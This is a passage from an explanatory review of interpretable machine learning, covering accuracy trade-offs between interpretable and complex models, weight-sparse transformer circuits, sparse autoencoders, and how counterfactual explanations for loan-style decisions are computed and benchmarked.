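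Their results for trees fit Rudin's account less well. They compared GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for provably optimal trees using yes-or-no features, with ordinary trees limited to six levels of splits. On these datasets, GOSDT's trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but slightly less accurate. A poor search algorithm may therefore not be the reason Breiman gave trees a B.

The comparison included no random forests, boosted ensembles or large neural networks, so it cannot show how much accuracy the best interpretable model gives up. Its definition of interpretability is also broader than Rudin's. An Explainable Boosting Machine with 50 features has 50 curves, plus any terms for pairs of features, which is too much to fit on an index card.

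### Interpretable and complex models on the same tables

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) directly compare complex and interpretable models. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which score a case by its similarity to selected training cases). They also fitted a linear model and an additive model made of smooth curves called splines. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

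| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the four complex model types | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The additive model thus closed half the gap between the linear model and the complex ones. Out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, it would rank about 17 fewer correctly than the complex models would.

The study used 13 real datasets, but these figures come from only the eight with a yes-or-no outcome, which the AUC requires. The complex models' figure is also an average over four types, so an analyst who picked the best type for each dataset could have done better. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features. A less than ideal choice of splines could also have contributed.

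Their main aim was to test explanations. They computed Shapley values for the complex models, averaged them into one curve per feature, and added up the curves to make predictions, which had an AUC of 0.895. Someone given one curve per feature to explain a complex model therefore learns no more about the outcome than they would from an additive model. The complex model uses interactions between features to predict better, but the curves leave them out.

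Single trees provide a stricter test, because a short tree is easier to follow than dozens of curves. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) compared a carefully optimised tree with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting trees. On the 17 datasets in the main comparison, the tree was less accurate by a median of 1.5 percentage points. The gap was below 2 points on 11 datasets and reached 6.6 points on the worst.

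On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit from FICO, the tree was right 70.5 per cent of the time and XGBoost 71.2 per cent. The tree made about six more errors per 1,000 applicants, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, which is about 1.1 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer XGBoost for this lending task.

An organisation cannot easily tell in advance whether its data will behave like this. XGBoost's accuracy was 83 per cent on the dataset with the largest gap and 80 per cent on one where the single tree did slightly better. A model's errors may come from noise that no model can overcome or from a pattern it has missed, and its accuracy does not distinguish between the two. To find out, the organisation has to build a good interpretable model and a good complex one and compare them.

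Newer complex models could also widen the gap. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It takes a whole table of past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. On the *TabArena* benchmark the same year, such foundation models excelled on smaller datasets, while boosted trees remained competitive. These results challenge Rudin's statement that neural networks have made no progress on noisy problems and cannot make any.

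These benchmark results do not establish that the accuracy gap has reopened for loans or other noisy outcomes, because a method can win on most datasets by small amounts and benchmarks mix noisy outcomes with nearly predictable ones. Neither Selbæk and Hammer nor Heile and colleagues included a foundation model among their complex models, so the gaps they measured may be smaller than the gaps with today's models.

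### When conditions change after training

Most of these comparisons split one dataset at random and test on part of it, so the test cases come from the same period and place as the training cases. Once a lender starts using a model, the economy, the applicants or the way the lender records income may change.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, show how such a change can favour a linear model. They divide the best possible prediction into a linear part, which stays the same in the new setting, and a nonlinear remainder, which may change. A flexible model learns both parts, while a linear model learns only the first. If g_s is the remainder in the training setting and g_t the remainder in the new one, the flexible model's mean squared error in the new setting minus the linear model's is

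E[g_s²] − 2E[g_s g_t]

where E denotes the average over cases. If the remainder keeps its shape but has only 30 per cent of its former strength, leaving it out adds 0.09 × E[g_s²] to the linear model's error. The flexible model overshoots by the missing 70 per cent, which adds 0.49 × E[g_s²]. The two models tie when the remainder keeps half its strength, and the flexible model wins if it keeps more.

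The result is derived exactly, by algebra, for two ideal models, assuming no errors from limited data and no change in how often each combination of features occurs. It doesn't show how often real nonlinear patterns weaken this much. Lin and colleagues also stress that a linear relationship can change, which would leave the linear model unprotected.

Billa and colleagues tested a different kind of change by training models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and testing them on the remaining quarter. For numerical outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine, symbolic regression and the additive neural network stayed at the top, but the polynomial model and decision trees fell in the ranking. Flexibility did not generally become a disadvantage in this test, but cutting out part of the outcome range is artificial. A lender would learn more from testing its models on applications from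 a later year.

### Sending only the hard cases to a complex model

An organisation can use different kinds of model for different people. Heile and colleagues train "defer trees", in which a leaf can either give a prediction or pass the case on to the next model. Cases go through a series of small trees, and any that every tree passes on go to a complex model such as XGBoost.

The training procedure penalises each split, each wrong prediction and each case passed to the complex model. Let η be the penalty for passing on one case, measured in errors. Suppose a leaf contains 100 cases, of which the best single label gets 20 wrong and the complex model gets 12 wrong. The penalty is 20 for labelling the leaf and 12 + 100η for passing its cases on, so passing them on is better if η is below 0.08. With a higher η, the trees make more of the decisions, but there are more errors.

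The complex model can appear better in some region only because it has memorised the training cases there. A tree would then defer those cases to the complex model even though its advantage on them is false. To reduce this risk, the procedure retrains the complex model at each stage, giving full weight to the deferred cases and less weight to the others, depending on their distance from the deferred region.

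Heile and colleagues averaged accuracy over five random splits of each dataset and allowed the trees to pass at most 25 per cent of cases to XGBoost. These are the percentages of correct predictions on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Single tree | Defer trees | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Adult (income) | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
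| Magic (telescope signals) | 85.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

The defer trees came within 1 point of XGBoost on 16 of the 17 datasets in the full comparison. They came within 2 points on all 25 datasets in a larger collection when they could pass about 40 per cent of cases to the complex model.

The trees that make most of the decisions are short. When up to half of the cases could go to XGBoost, the trees needed an average of at most 7.5 tests per case on every dataset for the method to come within 2 points of XGBoost's accuracy. The method therefore gives up little accuracy overall, but it explains some people's decisions less well than others'. A borrower refused by the trees can receive the complete list of tests that led to the refusal, while one whose application reaches XGBoost can learn which tests sent it there but still needs a post-hoc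 explanation of the decision itself.

### Whether people understand the simpler model

These comparisons assume that a small tree or an additive model is easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with people in two public-policy settings. They measured whether participants could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well participants thought they understood the model.

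Complex models were about as explainable to the participants as interpretable ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models also have weaknesses as explanations, and that additional information about a model can confuse people. Two settings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results mean that an organisation should not assume that giving up accuracy will improve its staff's understanding.

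An auditor with enough time can still check an interpretable model's whole calculation, whether or not an ordinary user can predict its output at a glance. The experiment did not measure this advantage.

### Design effort and computing time

A simple model may predict badly because no simple model can do better on the task, or because too little work went into it. Rudin describes a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.

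Power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin credits interpretability with making the whole system more accurate. The improvement also required time from people who knew the electrical grid, and cleaner data could have helped a complex model too. An experiment that trains every method automatically on a fixed dataset leaves this work out, so it may underestimate both how accurate an interpretable model can be and how much work it takes to build.

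Some interpretable methods also require much more computation than others. Finding the best small tree is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. The more expressive interpretable methods, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, generally needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler ones.

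Training often remains short despite these ratios, because the starting point is often a fraction of a second. Heile and colleagues report a median training time of 55 seconds and a mean of 132 seconds for their defer trees. A lender that retrains its model once a month would hardly notice the difference. The computers available to Breiman in 1984 could not have carried out such a search, so the loss of accuracy he saw may have been partly due to a shortage of computing power. Computing power is still the main obstacle for language models.

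### Training a language model with few connections

Rudin's argument does not imply that a small decision tree could write computer code. Researchers who want a more interpretable language model have to change the neural network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero.

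After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. All the weights can be nonzero at first, and the number allowed falls gradually during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then exchange information with only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units, as networks do in superposition.

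The trained model still contains far more connections than a person can follow, so the researchers look for the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it.

To find the circuit for a task, a program attaches an on-off switch to every node, which is a neuron or a channel that carries information between layers. It then adjusts the switches to minimise a combination of the error on the task and the size of the remaining circuit. A switched-off node outputs its average value over the training text, rather than zero, so its output no longer depends on the particular input. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit.

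The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model writes.

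Gao and colleagues compared the circuits in a sparse model with those in a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. They chose two models with about the same pretraining loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next. At the same task accuracy, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is evidence that the model depended on them.

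A small circuit can still be incomprehensible, so the researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close brackets wrongly in long lists, a failure that the original test examples did not contain. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

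### How size and sparsity affect performance

Because the two models had matching pretraining loss, the sixteenfold difference does not measure how much sparsity worsens predictions. Gao and colleagues measured this by varying the number of nonzero weights while holding the total number of weights fixed. Fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of the training text. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the predictions improved and the circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections.

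Making these models larger can therefore recover some of the lost performance, but it requires more computation. The zeros save little work during training, because the procedure still calculates how each zero weight should change. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, whereas commercial language models have billions of weights.

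Researchers have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with added layers that translate between the two models' internal values. If this worked, people could study the sparse model to understand the dense one without giving up the dense model's performance. The results are preliminary, and any error in the translation would make the sparse model an unfaithful explanation of the dense one.

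### Checking one weight at a time

The 20 tasks were simple, and a weight with a clear role in one of them may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for a short description of when each weight matters across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose descriptions of those places. A description might be "after a verb of speaking".

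They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the description applies leaves the loss 0.002 above the original, which recovers 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.009 above the original, which recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, so the description passes the threshold of 0.75. A description also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

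The strictest test required a description to keep working on ten separate samples of new text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

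The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share a design and differ mainly in sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models in their abstract, but this range does not match any of the rates in their main table.

Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. The rate was about a quarter among weights with a large effect on predictions. A successful description explains only when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what the weight contributes and how it combines with others.

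### The loss from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can apply sparse autoencoders to a finished language model without training a new one. Barez and colleagues treat these autoencoders separately from weight-sparse training, which they class as interpretability by design. An autoencoder only approximates the model's internal values. To measure what the approximation leaves out, researchers replace the original values with the approximate ones and check how much worse the model predicts text.

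In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers at OpenAI rewrote GPT-4's internal values using a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. That is a large loss, given how much developers spend to increase training compute tenfold.

The experiment measures how much of GPT-4's ability the dictionary fails to capture. Users never experience this loss, because the deployed model keeps its original internal values. If a developer ran the model on the rewritten values instead, the dictionary would describe exactly what the model used at that point, but the model would perform worse.

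## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can find a counterfactual by searching for an altered input that changes the model's decision. Many altered inputs usually qualify, so the search needs a rule for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues choose the one closest to the person's real details. Later methods measure closeness differently, search differently, or place further requirements on the result.

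### The objective and the distance measure

Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's real input, and x′ is the candidate counterfactual.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the wanted score. The squared difference is 0 when the candidate reaches that score.
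- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real input and the candidate.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much missing the wanted score counts compared with distance.

For the distance, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies. Suppose five customers have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 55 and 200. The median is 40, and the incomes differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 15 and 160. The MAD is the median of these differences, which is 15. If the richest customer earned 2,000 instead of 200, the MAD would still be 15, but the standard deviation would rise from 67 to 786. But the MAD is 0 when more than half of the customers share one value, as often happens with yes-or-no features. The formula would then divide by zero, so the program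 needs another scale for such features.

The refused loan applicant has an income of 40, debt of 12 and savings of 2, and is 0.5 points short. Suppose the MADs are 15 for income, 5 for debt and 4 for savings. Income then has the cheapest single change, but if its MAD were 8, debt would:

| Change | Distance if the income MAD is 15 | Distance if the income MAD is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
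| Debt falls by 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Savings rise by 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

Changing several features at once does not reduce the distance. With the first set of MADs, income adds 0.75 points to the score per unit of distance (0.05 × 15), compared with 0.5 for debt and 0.4 for savings. Shifting any of the change from income to another feature would therefore increase the distance.

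Squaring each scaled change before adding them up gives a different answer, because one large change then adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total. With the first set of MADs, the closest counterfactual raises income by 5.8, lowers debt by 1.3 and raises savings by 0.8. These changes add 0.29, 0.13 and 0.08 points, which together make up the shortfall.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance-exam score. One student had a below-average prediction. Three distance measures gave three different answers to the question of what would have made it average:

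| | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's real values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, each divided by the standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A GPA of 8.4 is impossible on the usual scale, which ends at about 4. The unscaled measure counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPAs vary far less. The student and the network are the same in every row, so the distance measure alone determines which explanation the student receives.

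### Raising λ until the decision changes

If λ is too small, the best candidate is the person's real input, because moving away from it costs more than missing the wanted score. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly with larger values of λ, until the candidate's score is close enough to the target. For the loan applicant, with a target score of 0 and the first set of MADs, the best candidates are:

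| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.00 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 43.33 | −0.333 |
| 10 | 48.67 | −0.067 |
| 100 | 49.87 | −0.007 |

However large λ becomes, this candidate falls slightly short of the threshold, so the lender would still refuse the loan. Setting a slightly higher target can solve this. With a target of 0.01 and λ at 100, the best income is 50.07, which scores 0.003, high enough for approval.

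### Measures of quality

Researchers judge counterfactuals by more than their distance. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods using these measures, among others. N is the number of people, f(x′ᵢ) is now the model's decision rather than its score, and y* is the wanted decision.

- Validity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*]. The bracket counts as 1 if the model makes the wanted decision and 0 if it does not, so this is the share of counterfactuals that work.
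- Proximity = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₂, the average straight-line distance between the real input and the counterfactual.
- Sparsity = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₀, the average number of changed features.
- Plausibility = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − zᵢⱼ‖₂, where zᵢ₁ to zᵢₖ are the k training cases nearest to the counterfactual. Ahmed and colleagues use k = 5.

Higher values are better for validity but worse for the other three measures. The measures can conflict. In the loan example, the counterfactual that changes all three features has a shorter straight-line distance, after scaling by the MADs, than the one that changes only income (0.51 compared with 0.67), but it is less sparse.

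The nearest training cases in the plausibility formula can include people the model refused, so a counterfactual may resemble real people without resembling anyone the model approved. Other researchers fit a probability model to the data and check how likely the counterfactual is under it.

Averages for proximity and sparsity often leave out the cases where a method fails. In Ahmed and colleagues' results, for example, one method succeeded for 19 of 50 people and changed 3.474 features on average, which is 66 changes divided by the 19 successes. A method that solves only the easy cases can therefore appear to give closer counterfactuals than one that solves them all.

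### Gradient search

For a neural network, a program can use the gradient of the objective to move every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, then recalculate the gradient and repeat. The search can get stuck at a local minimum, a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

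This method needs a model whose score changes smoothly. A decision tree gives the same output everywhere within a leaf, so the gradient there is 0 and does not indicate how to change the input.

The search can also return impossible values for categorical features. In the law-school data, race took only the values 0 and 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by fixing race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then keeping the closer counterfactual. With ten binary features, the same approach would take 1,024 runs.

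In theory, a distance based on absolute changes leaves many features untouched, as in the loan example. But small numerical steps rarely return a feature to exactly its original value. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) tested the Wachter search on six datasets and found that its counterfactuals changed every numerical feature.

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective combines their average prediction error and average distance from the person, and subtracts a term for diversity. For two counterfactuals separated by a distance d, the diversity is

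1 − 1/(1 + d)²

For larger sets, DiCE measures diversity with the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between them. Two identical counterfactuals have a diversity of 0. In the loan example, with the first set of MADs, "income up by 10" and "income up by 11" have a diversity of 0.12, while "income up by 10" and "debt down by 5" have a diversity of 0.86 and give the applicant a more meaningful choice.

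DiCE also replaces the squared error with a loss that falls to 0 once the score passes the threshold by a set margin, so a candidate isn't penalized for scoring higher than necessary. After the search, DiCE restores the original values of numerical features that didn't need to change. It still needs gradients and a separate search for each person.

Gradient search can also produce unrealistic inputs. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers use essentially the same calculation to make adversarial images, which are changed slightly to fool a classifier. Such an image is close to the original but may not resemble anything a camera would produce. They conclude that a counterfactual's realism matters at least as much as its closeness to the original input.

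### Exact solvers

A solver that can use the model's internal structure can guarantee that no counterfactual is closer than the one it found. This is easy for the linear loan model, because the solver only has to compare how many points each feature adds per unit of distance.

For a decision tree, the program can check every leaf that ends in approval. In the lender's small tree, the applicant can reach one such leaf by raising income to 45, a distance of 5/15 = 0.33, and another by raising savings to 6, a distance of 4/4 = 1. The closest counterfactual is therefore an income of 45.

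Finding a counterfactual for a forest is much harder because the decision depends on all its trees. Feature Tweak, a method from 2017, takes each path to approval in a single tree and changes the applicant's details just enough to follow it. It then runs each altered application through the whole forest and keeps the one closest to the original among those the forest approves. It can miss a closer counterfactual because it considers only one path at a time. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on forests of 100 trees. It found a counterfactual for every person, but took between 15 minutes and 11 hours per dataset for at most 50 people.

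Exact methods can handle small neural networks if each unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. These methods add a yes-or-no variable for each unit and solve the resulting system of equations and inequalities. The law-school network has 40 hidden units, so it could have up to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) on-off patterns. A solver can rule out many patterns without checking them one by one, but the work can still grow exponentially with the network's size.

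LiCE, a solver from 2025, also requires the counterfactual to be likely under a probability model of the data. In tests reported by Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) in *PAR*, it changed only 1.2 features on average on the German Credit dataset and took a median of 2.9 seconds per person. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it took 122.5 seconds and its validity was 6 per cent.

### Searching through a generative model

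Some methods look for realistic counterfactuals with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the data. One compresses a case into a short code, and the other turns a code back into a case. The search changes the code instead of the original features.

Suppose income and savings usually rise together, and the autoencoder has learned to represent both with a single number, z. If increasing z by 1 adds 10 to income and 2 to savings, it adds 0.7 points to the loan score. The applicant needs z to increase by about 0.71, which raises income by 7.1 and savings by 1.4. The counterfactual changes two features, but it follows a pattern found among real customers.

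REVISE searches for the code by following gradients. At each step, it decodes the candidate and measures its distance from the person's original details. C-CHVAE tries random codes within a growing sphere around the person's own code until a decoded case gets the desired decision. It doesn't need gradients from the classifier, but it may need many predictions.

Both depend on the quality of the autoencoder. If it reproduces the applicant's savings as 4 instead of 2, the counterfactual will include a change of 2 that has nothing to do with the lender's model. An autoencoder may also represent unusual people poorly, and decoding can blur categories.

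### Real cases and repeated queries

FACE searches only among real cases. It links people with similar details into a network, where routes count as shorter if they pass through regions with many cases. It then finds the shortest route from the refused person to someone the model approves with enough confidence. The result is that person's profile, along with the profiles on the route. FACE needs a collection of cases and the model's predictions for them, but no gradients.

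A method that searches for a connected route through existing cases can fail if the data contain too few suitable cases or no such route. In Sabu and colleagues' results, the version that links each case to its nearest neighbours had a validity of 100 per cent on German Credit but only 9 per cent on Give Me Some Credit.

Growing Spheres only needs to query the model. It tests random points in a sphere around the applicant, shrinking the sphere if it finds approvals and expanding it if it finds none. Once it has a close approved point, it resets features to their original values one at a time, as long as the model still approves.

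Random search becomes inefficient when there are many features. With 100 features, a flat decision boundary is typically about ten times as far away in a random direction as it is at its nearest point, if that direction reaches the boundary at all. On the Adult income dataset, which has 51 columns after encoding, Ahmed and colleagues found that Growing Spheres changed about 17 columns and produced the most distant counterfactuals of any method they tested.

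Another option is to fit a simple surrogate model to the opaque model's predictions near the applicant and compute a counterfactual from the surrogate. This can be fast, but the counterfactual may not change the opaque model's decision if the surrogate is inaccurate near the decision boundary.

### Generators trained in advance

The methods described so far run a new search for each person. An amortised method does most of the computation in advance by training a generator, a network that can then produce counterfactuals quickly for any number of people.

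PAR first divides each numerical feature into ranges. It fits one probability model to accepted cases and another to refused cases, then trains a generator that gives a probability for every range of every changeable feature. The training loss is lower for counterfactuals that the classifier accepts, that are likely among accepted cases and unlikely among refused ones, and that change few features. To explain a decision, PAR selects the most likely range for each feature. A short local search then removes unnecessary changes or repairs a counterfactual that does not work.

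With this local search, PAR had a validity of 98 to 100 per cent on three datasets and took a little over a second per person, compared with 18 to 145 seconds for DiCE. But the validity figures are not directly comparable with those of the other methods, because Sabu and colleagues measured PAR's with classifiers that used the ranges and the others' with classifiers that used the original values. On German Credit, PAR changed an average of 3.6 features and LiCE changed 1.2.

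FlowCF needs less access to the classifier. The program pairs each refused case with its ten nearest accepted cases and trains a network F to turn one into the other. It then trains a second network to output a gate g between 0 and 1 for each feature. The combined result is

x′ = (1 − g) × x + g × F(x)

for each numerical feature. Finally, the program adjusts F so that the changes let through by the gates are as small as possible. When it explains a decision, it rounds each gate to 0 or 1. For example, F might propose an income of 50, debt of 8 and savings of 5 for the loan applicant. If only the gate for income is open, the counterfactual raises income to 50 and leaves the rest exactly as it was.

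During training, a third network imitates the classifier, so FlowCF needs the classifier's decisions but not its gradients. FlowCF does not query the classifier when it explains a decision, so some counterfactuals fail. Validity averaged 94 per cent over six datasets and was lowest, at 84 per cent, on a credit-default dataset. One query would reveal a failure, but the organisation would then need another way to find a valid counterfactual.

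Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report that FlowCF changed 29 per cent of numerical features, while DiCE, the next best method, changed 89 per cent. However, FlowCF changed 39 per cent of categorical features and DiCE only 15 per cent. On the Adult dataset, which has four numerical features and eight categorical ones, FlowCF changed about 4.9 features in total and DiCE 3.2, but FlowCF changed fewer than DiCE on the other three datasets with both kinds of feature.

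Who can use a method depends on what access to the model it requires. For example, a consumer group that can only submit test applications cannot use gradient search.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter search, DiCE | Gradients | Typical spread of each feature |
| Exact solvers | Full structure and weights | None for the basic version |
| REVISE | Gradients | An autoencoder trained on similar data |
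| C-CHVAE | Predictions | An autoencoder trained on similar data |
| FACE | Predictions | A collection of real cases |
| Growing Spheres | Predictions, often many per person | None |
| PAR | Gradients during training, predictions afterwards | Probability models of accepted and refused cases |
| FlowCF | Decisions during training, none afterwards | Training cases |

### Results on linear models and neural networks

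Ahmed and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, with at most 50 people for each combination of method, model and dataset. COMPAS contains criminal-justice records, and the wanted decision is a prediction that the person will not reoffend. The table compares a linear model with a small neural network with two hidden layers. The last three columns are for the network, and the time is the total for all 50 people. CFVAE trains an autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly, CoGS is a genetic search that repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates, and LARR uses a surrogate.

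| Method | Validity, linear model | Validity, network | Features changed | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 40.2 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 255.2 |
| REVISE | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| C-CHVAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| CFVAE | 1.00 | 0.38 | 3.47 | 1.53 | 0.5 |
| FACE | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
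| CoGS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| LARR | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.6 |

Several methods that always succeeded on the linear model often failed on the network. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these methods rely on the model being roughly linear near the person or work poorly with the network's gradients. The Wachter search also slowed from 0.9 seconds to 40. DiCE remained fully valid but took about 5 seconds per person. Seven other methods were also fully valid on both models, and four of them finished all 50 cases in under 1.5 seconds. An organisation that uses a neural network can therefore still get counterfactuals that are both reliable and fast to compute.

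Despite the extra difficulty, the network performed only slightly better than the linear model. Its accuracy was 69.4 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent for the linear model, but their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.742 and 0.741.

The exact size of the drop in validity is uncertain. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS test with four random samples of people, average validity on the network was 0.88 for the Wachter search and 0.77 for CFVAE, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03. CFVAE had scored 0.38 in the original test. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a rise that large, so something else about the runs may have differed. The methods with perfect validity on both models kept it in the repeated test, and LARR again failed completely on the network.

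The effect also varied by dataset. CFVAE had perfect validity on the network for both the Adult and Credit datasets. On Adult, the Wachter search achieved a validity of only 0.68 on the linear model and 0.44 on the network. The search can't get stuck in local minima on a linear model, so its failures there probably come from the program's settings or its treatment of categories. Ahmed and colleagues used the settings from the original papers or code where they could, and did not tune every method for each dataset.

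In *Benchmarking Instance-Centric Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), Moreira and colleagues tested four algorithms on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, and concluded that the type of model had little effect on the counterfactuals. Particular methods can still fail badly when the overall effect is small, and the two benchmarks tested different sets of methods.

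In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which uses a probability model of the data, had near-perfect validity and produced likely counterfactuals. CADEX, a gradient method, produced counterfactuals that were closer to the original inputs but less likely. DiCE changed the fewest features. The averages combine results for logistic regression and a neural network, so they do not isolate the effect of using a more complex model.

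Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for one explanation covering many people. AReS, which searches for a general rule, had a validity of only 0.17 on the Adult dataset. GLANCE did much better by dividing people into groups and finding changes for each group.

Results for the same method can differ greatly between benchmarks. The Wachter search changed exactly one feature per person in Ahmed and colleagues' COMPAS test, but it changed every numerical feature in Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's experiments. The two studies used different datasets, classifiers and search programs. An organisation therefore needs to test a particular implementation on its own model before relying on a published ranking.

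## Which changes a person can make

A search for the closest counterfactual may find that a refused applicant would have got the loan if they had been five years younger. To produce usable advice, a program must limit its search to changes the person could make.

### Action sets

Ustun and colleagues represent a change as an action a, a list with one number per feature. An applicant with features x who takes the action ends up with x + a. The action set A(x) contains every action open to that applicant. It depends on x because the same change can be possible for one person and impossible for another. For example, someone without a doctorate can earn one, but nobody can give one up.

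An analyst defines the action set by writing down constraints. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give examples of the main kinds:

| Constraint | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No change possible | Number of dependants | The action leaves it as it is |
| One direction only | Having applied before | Can go from no to yes, but not back |
| Bounds | Number of accounts | Must end as a whole number no greater than 10 |
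| Linked categories | Married, single | Exactly one must be true afterwards |
| Logical link | Employment, weekly working hours | Hours must be 0 without a job |
| Link through time | Years of account history, age | Age rises by at least as many years |

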